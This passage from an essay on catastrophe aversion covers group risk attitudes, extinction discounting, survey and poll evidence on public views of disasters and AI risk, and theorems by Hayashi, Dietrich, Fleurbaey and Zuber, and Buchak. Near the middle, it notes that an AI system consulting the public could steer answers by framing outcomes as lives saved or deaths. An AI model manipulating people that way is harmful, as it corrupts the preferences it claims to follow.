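| Starting point | 50% and 25% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, slightly negative correlation | 37.5% each | −0.07 | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, strongly negative correlation | 37.5% each | −0.6 | 0% |
| Equal risks, perfect correlation | 37.5% each | 1 | 37.5% |

In Keeney's case, a correlation of −0.03 after the change would remove the conflict. The starting correlation can matter even more. If the 15% and 5% risks come from the same river, and the safer person dies only in floods that also kill the other, the chance that both die is 5%. Giving each person an independent risk of 10% would cut that chance to 1%. A planner who wants both fairness and protection from catastrophe should therefore look for policies that equalise people's risks and make them less correlated. With more than two people, the analysis is harder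 because the correlations between pairs no longer determine the distribution of total deaths.

Often nobody knows how the risks are correlated. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict then returns in a different form. If two people face risks of 15% and 5%, the chance that both die could be anything from 0% to 5%. Equalising the risks at 10% each raises the maximum to 10%. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in general, one allocation of survival chances is more equal than another exactly when it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows, and possibly more.

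In their opening example, a planner can either protect two of three buildings completely against an earthquake or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. Exactly one building will collapse under the unequal allocation, while the equal one may carry a one-third chance that all three do.

How much this matters depends on the planner's attitude to unknown probabilities. Blanchet and colleagues score each option by a weighted average of its expected utility under the worst possible dependence between the risks, with weight α, and under the best, with weight 1 − α. If the planner's utility is minus the square of the number of deaths, the 15% and 5% risks score −(0.2 + 0.1α) and the equal risks score −(0.2 + 0.2α), so the planner prefers the unequal risks for any α above zero. In general, a planner always favours equality only if α is zero or utility is risk-seeking in the number of deaths,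 and always avoids ambiguity only if α is one or utility is risk-averse. A planner can meet both requirements only by being indifferent between all allocations with the same expected deaths.

When the planner distributes money or equipment instead of survival chances, the general theorem assumes that extra protection has constant or increasing returns. It does not cover the common case of diminishing returns, where the first sandbags do the most good. In that case, spreading resources equally could reduce expected losses enough to outweigh the added ambiguity.

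### Extinction and future generations

The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a catastrophe-averse group function that Rheinberger and Treich write as

W = (1/ε)·[1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…(1 − εuₙ)].

This is the multiplicative function with equal weights of 1 and K = −ε, so a positive ε means catastrophe aversion. If the members are successive generations and a generation that never exists has a utility of zero, the planner discounts the future even though the formula treats all generations alike.

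Suppose each generation has utility u, and the world has a probability h of ending after each one. An extra unit of utility for generation t + 1 is worth (1 − h)(1 − εu) times as much as an extra unit for generation t. With h = 0.1% and εu = 0.05, people ten generations from now count for 59% as much as people today. A planner who added up utilities would count them at 99%. Lowering h to one in a million would raise the 59% to only 60%, so nearly all of the discounting comes from catastrophe aversion.

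The reason is that W can never exceed 1/ε. If the world lasts a very long time, W is already close to this limit, so further gains add almost nothing. The planner's choices therefore matter mainly in histories that end early, before distant generations exist. If the planner knew exactly when the world would end, every generation up to that date would count equally.

How much an economy saves may not show whether its planner has such preferences. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, compare these preferences with the standard model, which discounts future utility at a fixed rate and is neutral towards risks to total utility. They find that both models can account for the same economy as long as pollution carries no risk of collapse.

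The two models imply very different sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose the present generation could permanently lower h from 0.1% to 0.099%. A standard planner who discounts by 5% per generation would give up 0.37% of the present generation's utility for this. The catastrophe-averse planner, with εu = 0.05, would give up 19%. Both place the same value on the longer expected future, but the catastrophe-averse planner attaches much less importance to the sacrifice, because the world will probably last long enough to bring W close to its ceiling anyway.

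## Whether people want catastrophes weighted more heavily

For ordinary accidents, most of the evidence suggests that people don't want catastrophes weighted more heavily. If they did, that would be one reason to build catastrophe aversion into a group utility function. Rheinberger and Treich review studies in which people act as a planner and choose between options that could kill different numbers of people. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

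### Many small accidents or one large one

In 1983, Fischhoff offered people a choice between a fixed number of deaths and a gamble that might kill more or fewer. The death tolls ranged from 100 to 100,000, and in every version at least 70% chose the gamble. In 1984, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

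Jones-Lee and Loomes put a similar question to 222 people about the London Underground in 1995. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to allocate a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents. Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that the Swedish public also gave priority to preventing frequent single-death accidents on the roads. Among public administrators, about 40% took each side and 20% were indifferent.

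Rheinberger (2010) estimated the strength of this attitude from choices between road-safety policies. It found that the badness of an accident grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so an accident that killed six people counted as much as 4.5 accidents that each killed one person.

The most lopsided result comes from an experiment by Keller and Sarin in the late 1980s. They asked 53 people to choose between two ways of distributing a fixed supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. Equal doses would leave every islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to 50 islanders would leave those 50 with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion because equal doses make the death toll more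 variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, which is unlikely to have influenced anyone's choice. The participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

Hammerton and colleagues found the opposite attitude in 1982. They asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 each face an independent 1% risk of death. Of the 118, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which avoids a 26% chance of two or more deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to let all 100 face the risk.

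Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French officials what probability would make an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths as bad as a 10% chance of an accident with 10 deaths. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would answer 1% and 0.1%. The officials' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had the constraints of their jobs in mind.

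Itaoka and colleagues (2006) also found catastrophe aversion in a study of what people would pay for safer electricity generation. In the study's scenarios, a nuclear accident could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than on how likely it was. This focus favours preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that respondents thought probability should count for less.

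### Why the answers vary

Wording alone can change which option most people choose. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another would have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, as 400 for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600, 78% chose the gamble.

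Druckman (2001) tried a version that stated both the deaths and the lives saved. The certain programme got 43% of the votes, compared with 68% in the version that stated only lives saved and 23% in the version that stated only deaths. Most accident studies count deaths, so their wording probably exaggerates people's taste for gambles. But the balanced wording didn't produce a majority for catastrophe aversion either.

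The type of accident matters too. People dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them, whereas road accidents are familiar and drivers feel they can avoid them. This may be why Itaoka and Rheinberger got opposite results with similar methods. Rheinberger's participants also said a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but they tended to see a rare large one as bad luck.

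Another explanation is psychophysical numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that when many lives were at risk, people were largely insensitive to how many a programme saved. The death of 1,000 people may therefore feel less than ten times as bad as the death of 100. When people gamble with money, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which should make them more concerned about rare disasters. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological factors outweigh this tendency when lives are at stake.

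All these studies use hypothetical choices, because no experimenter can attach real deaths to people's answers. Most of the scenarios also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and participants usually don't have to consider what their choice would cost. The studies therefore reveal little about people's attitudes to the end of a civilisation.

Using real money in experiments gives people an incentive to choose carefully, but it doesn't solve the other problems with measuring their preferences. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that hit others at the same time. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups of six players with €40 each had to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. If every player had contributed €2 a round, each would have kept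 €20 for certain, compared with an average of €4 if nobody contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. The failures don't necessarily show that players preferred to risk the shared loss, since each player also had to guess what the others would do, and later experiments found that groups did far better when they could communicate.

### Sunstein's three problems

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) imagines three environmental problems that each kill 200 people on average. The table shows how bad each problem is, relative to 200 certain deaths, if badness grows as the death toll raised to a given power.

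| Problem | Power of 0.84 | Power of 1 | Power of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 0.11 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Rheinberger estimated the power of 0.84 from accidents with a handful of deaths, and nobody knows whether it holds for millions of deaths. At that scale, a small change in the power has a large effect. For example, a power of 1.1 would make the risk to 200 million people count four times as much as the certain deaths.

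Sunstein would give priority to the risk to 200 million people, about two thirds of the American population at the time. He argues that losing them would be far more than a million times worse for society than losing 200 people, so cost-benefit analysis should give catastrophic losses extra weight. This is most convincing as a claim about further harms, since the survivors would probably lose their government, their economy and most of the people they knew, but a plain sum can include those harms.

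Sunstein also worries that governments might in practice put this problem last, because people often neglect very unlikely dangers. This worry is compatible with his argument, in a book published two years earlier, that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events they can easily picture, such as plane crashes, and to ignore those that nobody has experienced.

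### Limits on large accidents

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it gives catastrophes no extra weight. One way to add weight is to raise that value. When Richard Posner (2004) estimated the cost of human extinction, he used $28 million per life to reflect the horror of the event, which came to $336 quadrillion for 12 billion people. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million per life in the mid-2010s.

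Some regulators limit the frequency of accidents that kill n or more people to C/n^α, where C is a constant. For hazardous installations, the Netherlands and Denmark have historically used the catastrophe-averse α = 2, while Britain and Hong Kong have used the neutral α = 1. The Dutch guideline allows accidents that kill at least 10 people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years.

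Regulators have often assumed that the public wants stricter treatment of catastrophes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones. Most of the surveys contradict this, although Itaoka and colleagues did find catastrophe aversion for nuclear power.

Rheinberger and Treich object that these limits have little basis in theory. A regulator who applies them judges a plant only by the accident size at which its risk is highest relative to the limit, and ignores its other risks. Suppose the limit is 0.001/n² a year, where n is the number of deaths. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 1.1 times in 10 million years would fail. A plant that had 100-death accidents 0.9 times in 10 million years and 10-death accidents 90 times in the same period would pass, although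 its expected death toll is nine times as high. Even a planner who weighted each accident by the square of its death toll would prefer the plant that failed.

### What the public accepts from AI

Surveys about AI involve much larger catastrophes, but few ask people to weigh a stated risk against a stated benefit. The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence asked 933 Australians to do this. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay, though many of them would not live to see it end. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

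That refusal is very cautious. Someone who expected to live another 40 years, and cared only about the number of years, would accept up to a one-third chance of immediate death for 20 more. Jones's model also justifies more risk than these respondents would take. With γ = 3 and no gain in lifespan, a 1.9% risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. The respondents who refused may have been thinking of future generations, or may have doubted that AI companies would deliver the benefits. Only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

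None of this shows catastrophe aversion in the strict sense, which requires comparing options with equal expected losses. If a catastrophe killed everyone, reducing its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save about 360 million lives on average. A planner who only added up lives could support a ten-year delay for that reason alone. The survey also found that 94% want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel illustrates how far AI falls short by equating its risk to five Dreamliner crashes a day. The comparison uses average deaths, so it gives a single catastrophe no more weight than the crashes.

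American polls from autumn 2026 show broad support for caution, but the numbers depend on the alternative on offer:

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead of other countries first. A slowdown seemed a good thing to 55% and a bad thing to 13%.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slow AI down. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
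- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, covered by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Fewer, 48%, wanted a pause, and 31% wanted development to continue.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults and found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, because they hope for medical breakthroughs and want to keep up with China. The public therefore does consider AI's benefits, but none of these polls gave people a probability of disaster to weigh against those benefits.

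The timing may have affected the results. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in early September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew attention to experts' estimates of extinction risk. Broader attitudes changed only slightly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39%, and Quinnipiac University Poll found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

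Two studies also show signs of numbing to catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and those about existential risk worked worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible developments on a scale from −100 to 100. AI that humans can no longer control scored −46 on average, slightly better than AI that reduces the need for personal relationships, at −49.

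### Deferring to stated attitudes

A designer who wanted an AI system to follow these attitudes would have little reason to make it catastrophe-averse about ordinary accidents. The studies even suggest giving large accidents less weight per death, but copying that would be a mistake if it comes from numbing, a failure to grasp large numbers. The designer would have more reason to follow people's preference for equal risks, because they defend it as fair. For the reservoir, where the stakes are financial, the insurance experiment suggests that residents might mind a loss somewhat less if all their neighbours suffered it too.

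For risks on the scale of civilisation, by contrast, a designer could reasonably infer that the system should accept long delays to reduce them and should not run a risk of several per cent, even for large benefits. In the Australian survey, the typical limit was around 1% for the benefits in that question. But half the respondents would not refuse a 1% risk, so a designer who set a lower limit would be overriding them, and the survey doesn't establish how to settle the disagreement.

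An AI system that consulted the public directly could also influence the answer. It could get a large majority for either of the two programmes by describing their outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Stating both is the obvious precaution, but when Druckman did this, respondents split 43% to 57%, which is weak support for any particular attitude to catastrophe.

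## Whether a group can have a risk attitude of its own

If an AI system defers to people's attitudes to risk, it should presumably become more cautious when everyone it serves does. Hayashi (2020) proves in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* that a group ranking can't meet this requirement and also follow unanimous preferences, unless one person's preferences decide everything. Economists can still calculate group risk aversion for a common outcome or an efficiently shared total, because in both cases a single number describes what happens to the group. The conflict arises when a decision also affects who gets what.

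### Hayashi's theorem

Hayashi studies rules that turn any set of individual preferences into a group ranking. Each person cares only about their own consumption, and both the members and the group maximise expected utility. Hayashi requires the rules to satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle and to make the group more risk-averse whenever every member becomes more risk-averse.

One ranking is more risk-averse than another if it places a gamble above a sure outcome only when the other does too. This comparison makes sense only between rankings that order sure outcomes the same way. When a person chooses between sums of money, this condition is easily met, because everyone prefers more. But for a group, a sure outcome is a division of money among its members, and two group rankings can differ on whether €49 each is better than €100 for Ann and nothing for Bob.

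According to the theorem, a rule that meets both requirements must copy one particular person's preferences as long as the members' rankings of sure outcomes stay the same. If those rankings change, the rule may copy a different person. If money is the only good and everyone wants more of it, the rankings never change, so the rule always copies the same person.

The proof starts with two situations in which each member ranks sure outcomes the same way but has a different attitude to risk. There is always a third situation in which every member is less risk-averse than in either of the first two. The group must then be less risk-averse there too, which is possible only if it ranks sure outcomes the same way in all three. So the group's ranking of sure outcomes can't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

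But Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and each member's attitude to risk determines how curved their utility function is. Suppose Ann and Bob both have positive weights. If their utility functions become more curved, the rate at which the group would trade Ann's money for Bob's changes, and no new weights can reverse this change for every division of the money between them. The conflict disappears only if one person has all the weight, because the group then has no need to trade one person's utility against the other's.

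Hayashi illustrates the problem with two people whose utility functions change from x to x^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The table uses ρ = ½ and adds up the expected utilities.

| Option | Risk-neutral members (u = x) | Risk-averse members (u = √x) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets €100 and Bob nothing, for certain | 100 | 10 |
| Even chance that both get €49 or both get €36 | 85 | 13 |

The group of risk-averse people takes the gamble that the group of risk-neutral people refuses. More curvature makes the group dislike inequality as well as risk, and here the dislike of inequality has the larger effect.

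The theorem requires at least one good that people can hold in different amounts, so it doesn't cover a decision that involves only a common outcome. Even in such a decision, a group can become less risk-averse when one of its members becomes more so. In the earlier example with CARA coefficients of 1 and 3, raising the higher coefficient to 4 made the group less risk-averse at good outcomes.

Hayashi sees two ways to resolve this problem. A group can let its members' attitudes to risk affect how it divides things even when nothing is uncertain. Or it can stop treating those attitudes as tastes for which people are responsible. Doing so weakens the case for following unanimous preferences between gambles.

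### What utility measures

The theorem raises an old question about what a utility function measures. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, describes it as combining a person's welfare with their attitude to risks to that welfare. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her money. Each extra euro may improve her life less than the last, while she is neutral about risks to her welfare. Or every euro may improve her life equally, and she dislikes risk. She would choose the same gambles in both cases, and a sum of utilities doesn't distinguish between them, but someone dividing money between Ann and Bob has a reason to care which explanation is true.

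Harsanyi held that a suitably scaled utility function measures welfare, and that risk aversion is a by-product of diminishing marginal welfare. Amartya Sen challenged this in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed the objection. They argued that the utility functions in Harsanyi's theorem have no special status, because other functions represent the same preferences. For example, raising e to the power of each person's expected utility and multiplying the results ranks every gamble exactly as adding the expected utilities does. The theorem therefore can't establish that the group is adding up welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument.

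If Harsanyi is right, the heavy weight of a catastrophic loss in the sum of utilities reflects how bad it is for the people who suffer it. On Sen's view, part of that weight may come from people's dislike of risk, which seems irrelevant once the loss has happened.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) criticises Harsanyi on different grounds. One of his axioms requires society's attitude to a person's risks to match that person's own, so society can't be more risk-averse than its members. The paper argues that people should be more careful when acting for society than in their own affairs. That would justify giving tail outcomes more weight than the sum of utilities does, but it would conflict seriously with unanimity. When a gamble affects only one person, the extra caution overrides that person's preferences without benefiting anyone else.

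### Separating welfare from attitudes to risk

Critics of Harsanyi long lacked a way to infer welfare from people's choices. Dietrich supplies one by making two main assumptions. The first is that a person's attitude to risks to welfare is constant. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. This is CARA with welfare in place of money, so utility is exponential in welfare:

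U = (1 − e^(−aW))/a,

where W is welfare and a is aversion to risk in welfare. When a is zero, utility and welfare coincide, as Harsanyi believed. The second assumption is that welfare can be arbitrarily high or low. If a person's utility has an upper limit but no lower one, that limit must be 1/a, which reveals a. Dietrich also gives everyone a welfare of 0 and a marginal welfare of 1 at a reference point such as the poverty line.

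For people with CRRA, the result is W = z·ln(x/z) and a = (γ − 1)/z, where z is wealth at the reference point. Everyone gets the same welfare from the same wealth, and γ affects only their attitude to risk. In the earlier example of efficient sharing, maximizing the sum of utilities gave €717 of the €20,000 total to the member with γ = 1 and the rest to the member with γ = 3. Maximizing the sum of welfare gives both members €10,000 each.

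By this measure, Harsanyi's sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that gains in welfare matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If people dislike risks to their welfare, their utility is a concave function of it, so adding up utilities gives extra weight to those with low welfare.

A group that adds up welfare still needs an attitude to risk. It could add up everyone's expected welfare, which ignores their dislike of risk. Or it could find each person's certainty equivalent and add up the welfare those sure outcomes would give. Dietrich proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", which puts the group's total welfare into the exponential formula and uses the average of the members' values of a.

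The table applies these rules to a valley where half the residents have γ = 1 and half have γ = 3. For the sum of utilities, both halves have equal marginal utility at present wealth.

| Rule | Value of raising the water, per resident | Satisfies ex ante Pareto | Group maximises expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | loss of €1,576 | yes | yes |
| Sum of expected welfare | gain of €767 | no | yes |
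| Sum of welfare at certainty equivalents | loss of €1,515 | yes | no |
| Risk-impartial, total welfare | loss of nearly €90,000 | no | yes |
| Risk-impartial, average welfare | gain of €89 | no | yes |

Dietrich's formula uses total welfare, which makes the group's caution depend on its size. The aversion a applies to each unit of welfare, and a million people have a million times as many units at stake as one person. The valley's relative risk aversion is 1,000,001, so the group treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dam failure as almost as bad as a certain one. It would also refuse a gamble in which everyone had a 99.9% chance of gaining €1,000 together and otherwise lost €1 each. If all the residents had γ = 2, they would unanimously want the water raised, but the formula would still rank raising it as the worse option.

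Using average welfare removes the effect of population size. The valley's relative risk aversion is then 2, the average of its residents' values, at every level of wealth. But this rule gives a disaster less weight than the sum of utilities does, because the cautious half no longer gains influence as outcomes get worse. If all residents had the same γ, the two rules would agree about the dam.

Dietrich's method of inferring welfare is also fragile, because it depends on utility at extreme outcomes. The CARA and CRRA residents from the first reservoir example respond almost identically to small gambles. With present wealth as the reference point, however, a dam failure would reduce the CARA resident's welfare by 90,000 units and the CRRA resident's by about 230,000. A planner could hardly work out which figure to use from choices over everyday stakes.

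### Letting risk attitudes affect distribution

The other response is to keep the sum of utilities and accept that attitudes to risk affect distribution. Fleurbaey and Zuber do this in "fair utilitarianism", their name for Harsanyi's sum with each person's utility function scaled to have the same level and slope at the poverty line.

The equal slopes follow from the principle that a riskless transfer of money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, as long as neither crosses the line. A stronger principle, covering every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, would conflict with ex ante Pareto whenever two people's utility functions differ in more than scale.

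The levels at which people's utilities are set equal matter when a decision affects who will exist or what their preferences will be. Fleurbaey and Zuber regard risk aversion as a burden, so a population facing a given risk is worse off if its members are more risk-averse. Zero-to-one scaling implies the opposite, because it gives the more risk-averse of two people higher utility at every outcome between the worst and the best. No scaling of these utilities can ensure that people with different risk attitudes always get equal expected utility from the same gamble, so none makes risk aversion neutral.

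Because fair utilitarianism is a weighted sum, it satisfies the Pareto principle and expected utility, but it can't give tail outcomes more weight than the members' own utility functions do. It does determine how much the cautious members' fears count. In the valley with γ = 1 and γ = 3, the rule favors keeping the water low if the poverty line is above about €44,000 and raising it if the line is lower. At a line of €15,000, raising the water is worth a sure gain of €662 to each resident.

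The rule also meets part of Hayashi's second requirement. Under efficient sharing with HARA utility functions, the group becomes more cautious near the poverty line when its members do. In very poor conditions, it also becomes more cautious when its most risk-averse member does. A disaster would create these conditions, so the failures of monotonicity at good outcomes matter less for catastrophic risk.

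The drawback of fair utilitarianism is that risk attitudes affect decisions that involve no risk. If two people are equally poor and a planner has €100 to give away, the theory favours the more risk-averse one. Dietrich objects to such transfers because they reward risk aversion, which doesn't seem to deserve a reward. Fleurbaey and Zuber can reply that the transfers compensate people for a burden, but it is hard to see what burden risk aversion imposes when nothing is uncertain.

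### A puzzle about individual well-being

*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) shows that the conflict arises even before people are added together, when a planner judges how well off each person is. The paper starts from statewise dominance, a basic principle of rationality: if one person is at least as well off as another however events turn out, that person is at least as well off beforehand. The planner must also respect each person's own preferences between gambles. Finally, attitudes to risk must not matter when there is no risk, so two people who rank sure outcomes identically are equally well off with the same sure outcome.

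No way of judging well-being satisfies all of these principles. Suppose one resident has γ = 1 and wants the water raised, while another has γ = 3 and wants it kept low. If the water is raised, both will have €101,000 if the dam holds and €10,000 if it fails, and they will be equally well off in either case. By statewise dominance, they are equally well off before anyone knows whether the dam will hold. They are also equally well off at the present water level. Raising the water must therefore be good for both or bad for both, which contradicts the preferences of one of them.

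A planner could give up statewise dominance and compare people's certainty equivalents. Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example with two equally likely states. One person, whose utility is the square root of income, receives €10,000 or €40,000. Another, who is risk-neutral, receives €9,000 or €37,000. Their certainty equivalents are €22,500 and €23,000, so the planner judges the first person worse off, although that person has more money in both states.

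Evaluating plans by people's certainty equivalents can lead a planner to choose one it is certain to regret. Suppose an education programme would make the next generation less risk-averse, but its cost would leave them poorer in every possible state. The programme might raise their certainty equivalents, yet once the uncertainty was resolved, the planner would want to cancel it. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this approach the least attractive option. It also gives tail outcomes no extra weight beyond what each person's own attitude to risk implies.

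A planner who gives up respect for people's risk preferences can choose one utility function for everyone who ranks sure outcomes the same way. If that function has γ = 3, the planner will keep the water low even in a valley where every resident has γ = 1 and wants it raised. The planner then gives a disaster more weight than the sum of the residents' utilities would, and still maximizes expected utility. But the planner could also choose a risk-neutral function and expose very cautious people to losses they dread. Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory that identifies a reasonable function, so the extra weight on disasters would come from the planner's own judgement.

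They still find this option reasonable when there is reason to doubt that people's risk attitudes are a good guide to their well-being. One person may refuse a gamble because they think about threats, while another accepts it because they think about opportunities. That difference doesn't obviously mean that the same outcome is worse for the first person.

The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk count even in cases without risk, as fair utilitarianism does. On this view, a very risk-averse person who gambles and wins counts as less well off than a bolder person who wins the same amount. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this reasonable too.

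### Unanimity only when outcomes are equal

Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the puzzle remains even if the planner follows unanimous preferences only for gambles that leave everyone equally well off in every state, since the dam is such a gamble. A planner who judges outcomes without regard to risk attitudes can't both raise the water for a valley where everyone has γ = 1 and keep it low for one where everyone has γ = 3.

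The restriction is more useful when the members and their preferences are fixed. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) combines it with expected utility for the group. As in Fleurbaey's earlier rule, the planner replaces the outcome in each state with its equally distributed equivalent, then adds up the members' weighted expected utilities for the resulting hypothetical gamble. When everyone's outcome is already equal, as in the valley, the rule is a weighted sum of utilities and gives a disaster no extra weight. It can give extra weight to disasters that leave some people much worse off than others, but doing so means sometimes overruling a unanimous preference for an unequal gamble.

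A slightly stronger Pareto principle also requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences when comparing a riskless but unequal outcome with an equal gamble. If risk attitudes must not affect the ranking of riskless outcomes, then under mild assumptions the planner has to judge each outcome solely by the position of the worst-off person.

Concern for the worst off doesn't always favour preventing catastrophes. Fleurbaey and Zuber apply their approach to climate change, where people today would pay to make a future catastrophe less likely. Their planner may pay more than one who adds up utilities if the catastrophe would leave future people worse off than people are today, but may pay less if it wouldn't. In the extreme case where only the worst-off person counts, and future people would be richer than today's even after a catastrophe, the present generation should pay nothing to prevent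 it.

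## Giving catastrophes more weight through their probabilities

People living below a dam could all agree on how bad its failure would be and still want that outcome to get more weight than its probability. Expected utility theory rules this out, because it weights every outcome by its probability alone. Since 2013, the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended an alternative in which people may rationally give bad outcomes extra weight. A planner acting for such people could be more cautious about disasters without making anyone's utility function more concave.

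### Risk-weighted expected utility

One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) transforms those chances first. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives the formula for outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ranked from worst to best:

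REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here p₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as x₂, and so on. The risk function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, REU equals expected utility. If r is strictly convex, as p² is, every uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant.

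Suppose the worst outcome has a probability of 1%. The chance of something better is 99%, and p² gives this a weight of 98.01%, which leaves 1.99% for the worst outcome. In the reservoir example, the weight of a dam failure rises from 0.1% to just under 0.2%. This lowers the value of raising the water from €909 to €818 for a resident whose utility is linear in money. For a resident with γ = 2, it turns a gain of €89 into a loss of €804.

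With p², a rare worst outcome gets a weight of at most twice its probability, however terrible it is. Concave utility has no such limit, because each further loss can count for more than the last. The effect of p² on unlikely gains is much larger. A 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of only 0.01%, a hundredth of its probability. This kind of risk avoidance therefore discourages long shots more than it protects against remote disasters.

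Buchak's theory can explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose first between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

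Many people prefer B to A and C to D. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of v. Under expected utility, preferring B to A requires v below 1.1, and preferring C to D requires v above 1.1. With r(p) = p², any v between 1.21 and 2.99 is consistent with both preferences. Defenders of expected utility reply that people who choose B may want to avoid the regret of drawing ticket 100 in gamble A, in which case the table leaves out part of what they care about.

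### A cautious default for other people

If several risk functions are reasonable, someone who chooses for others has to decide which one to use. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks they should use the other person's own risk function if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant reasonable one. Buchak argues that we shouldn't expose people to more than minimal risk unless we have some reason to think they would accept it. Since nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant, and recommends climate policies close to those of the precautionary principle.

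Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near r(0.5) = 1/6, which gives the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half. If the risk function r is a power of the probability p, the exponent must be about 2.6. A rare worst outcome then counts for about 2.6 times its probability, which is a modest increase for a one-in-a-million disaster. This weighting matters much more when good and bad outcomes are both fairly likely.

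Choosing the cautious option also deprives people who would have accepted the risk of an opportunity they wanted. Buchak treats being exposed to an unwanted risk as a more serious complaint than missing a gain. That is plausible for a medical treatment that could kill the patient, but less so when the cautious option leaves people in poverty.

### Respecting each person or evaluating the total

Buchak's principle covers decisions for one person. To extend it to a group, a planner can calculate each person's REU and add up the results, or add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and calculate the REU of the totals. With fixed probabilities and a fixed population, the two methods give the same result under expected utility but can give different results under REU, even if everyone has the same risk function.

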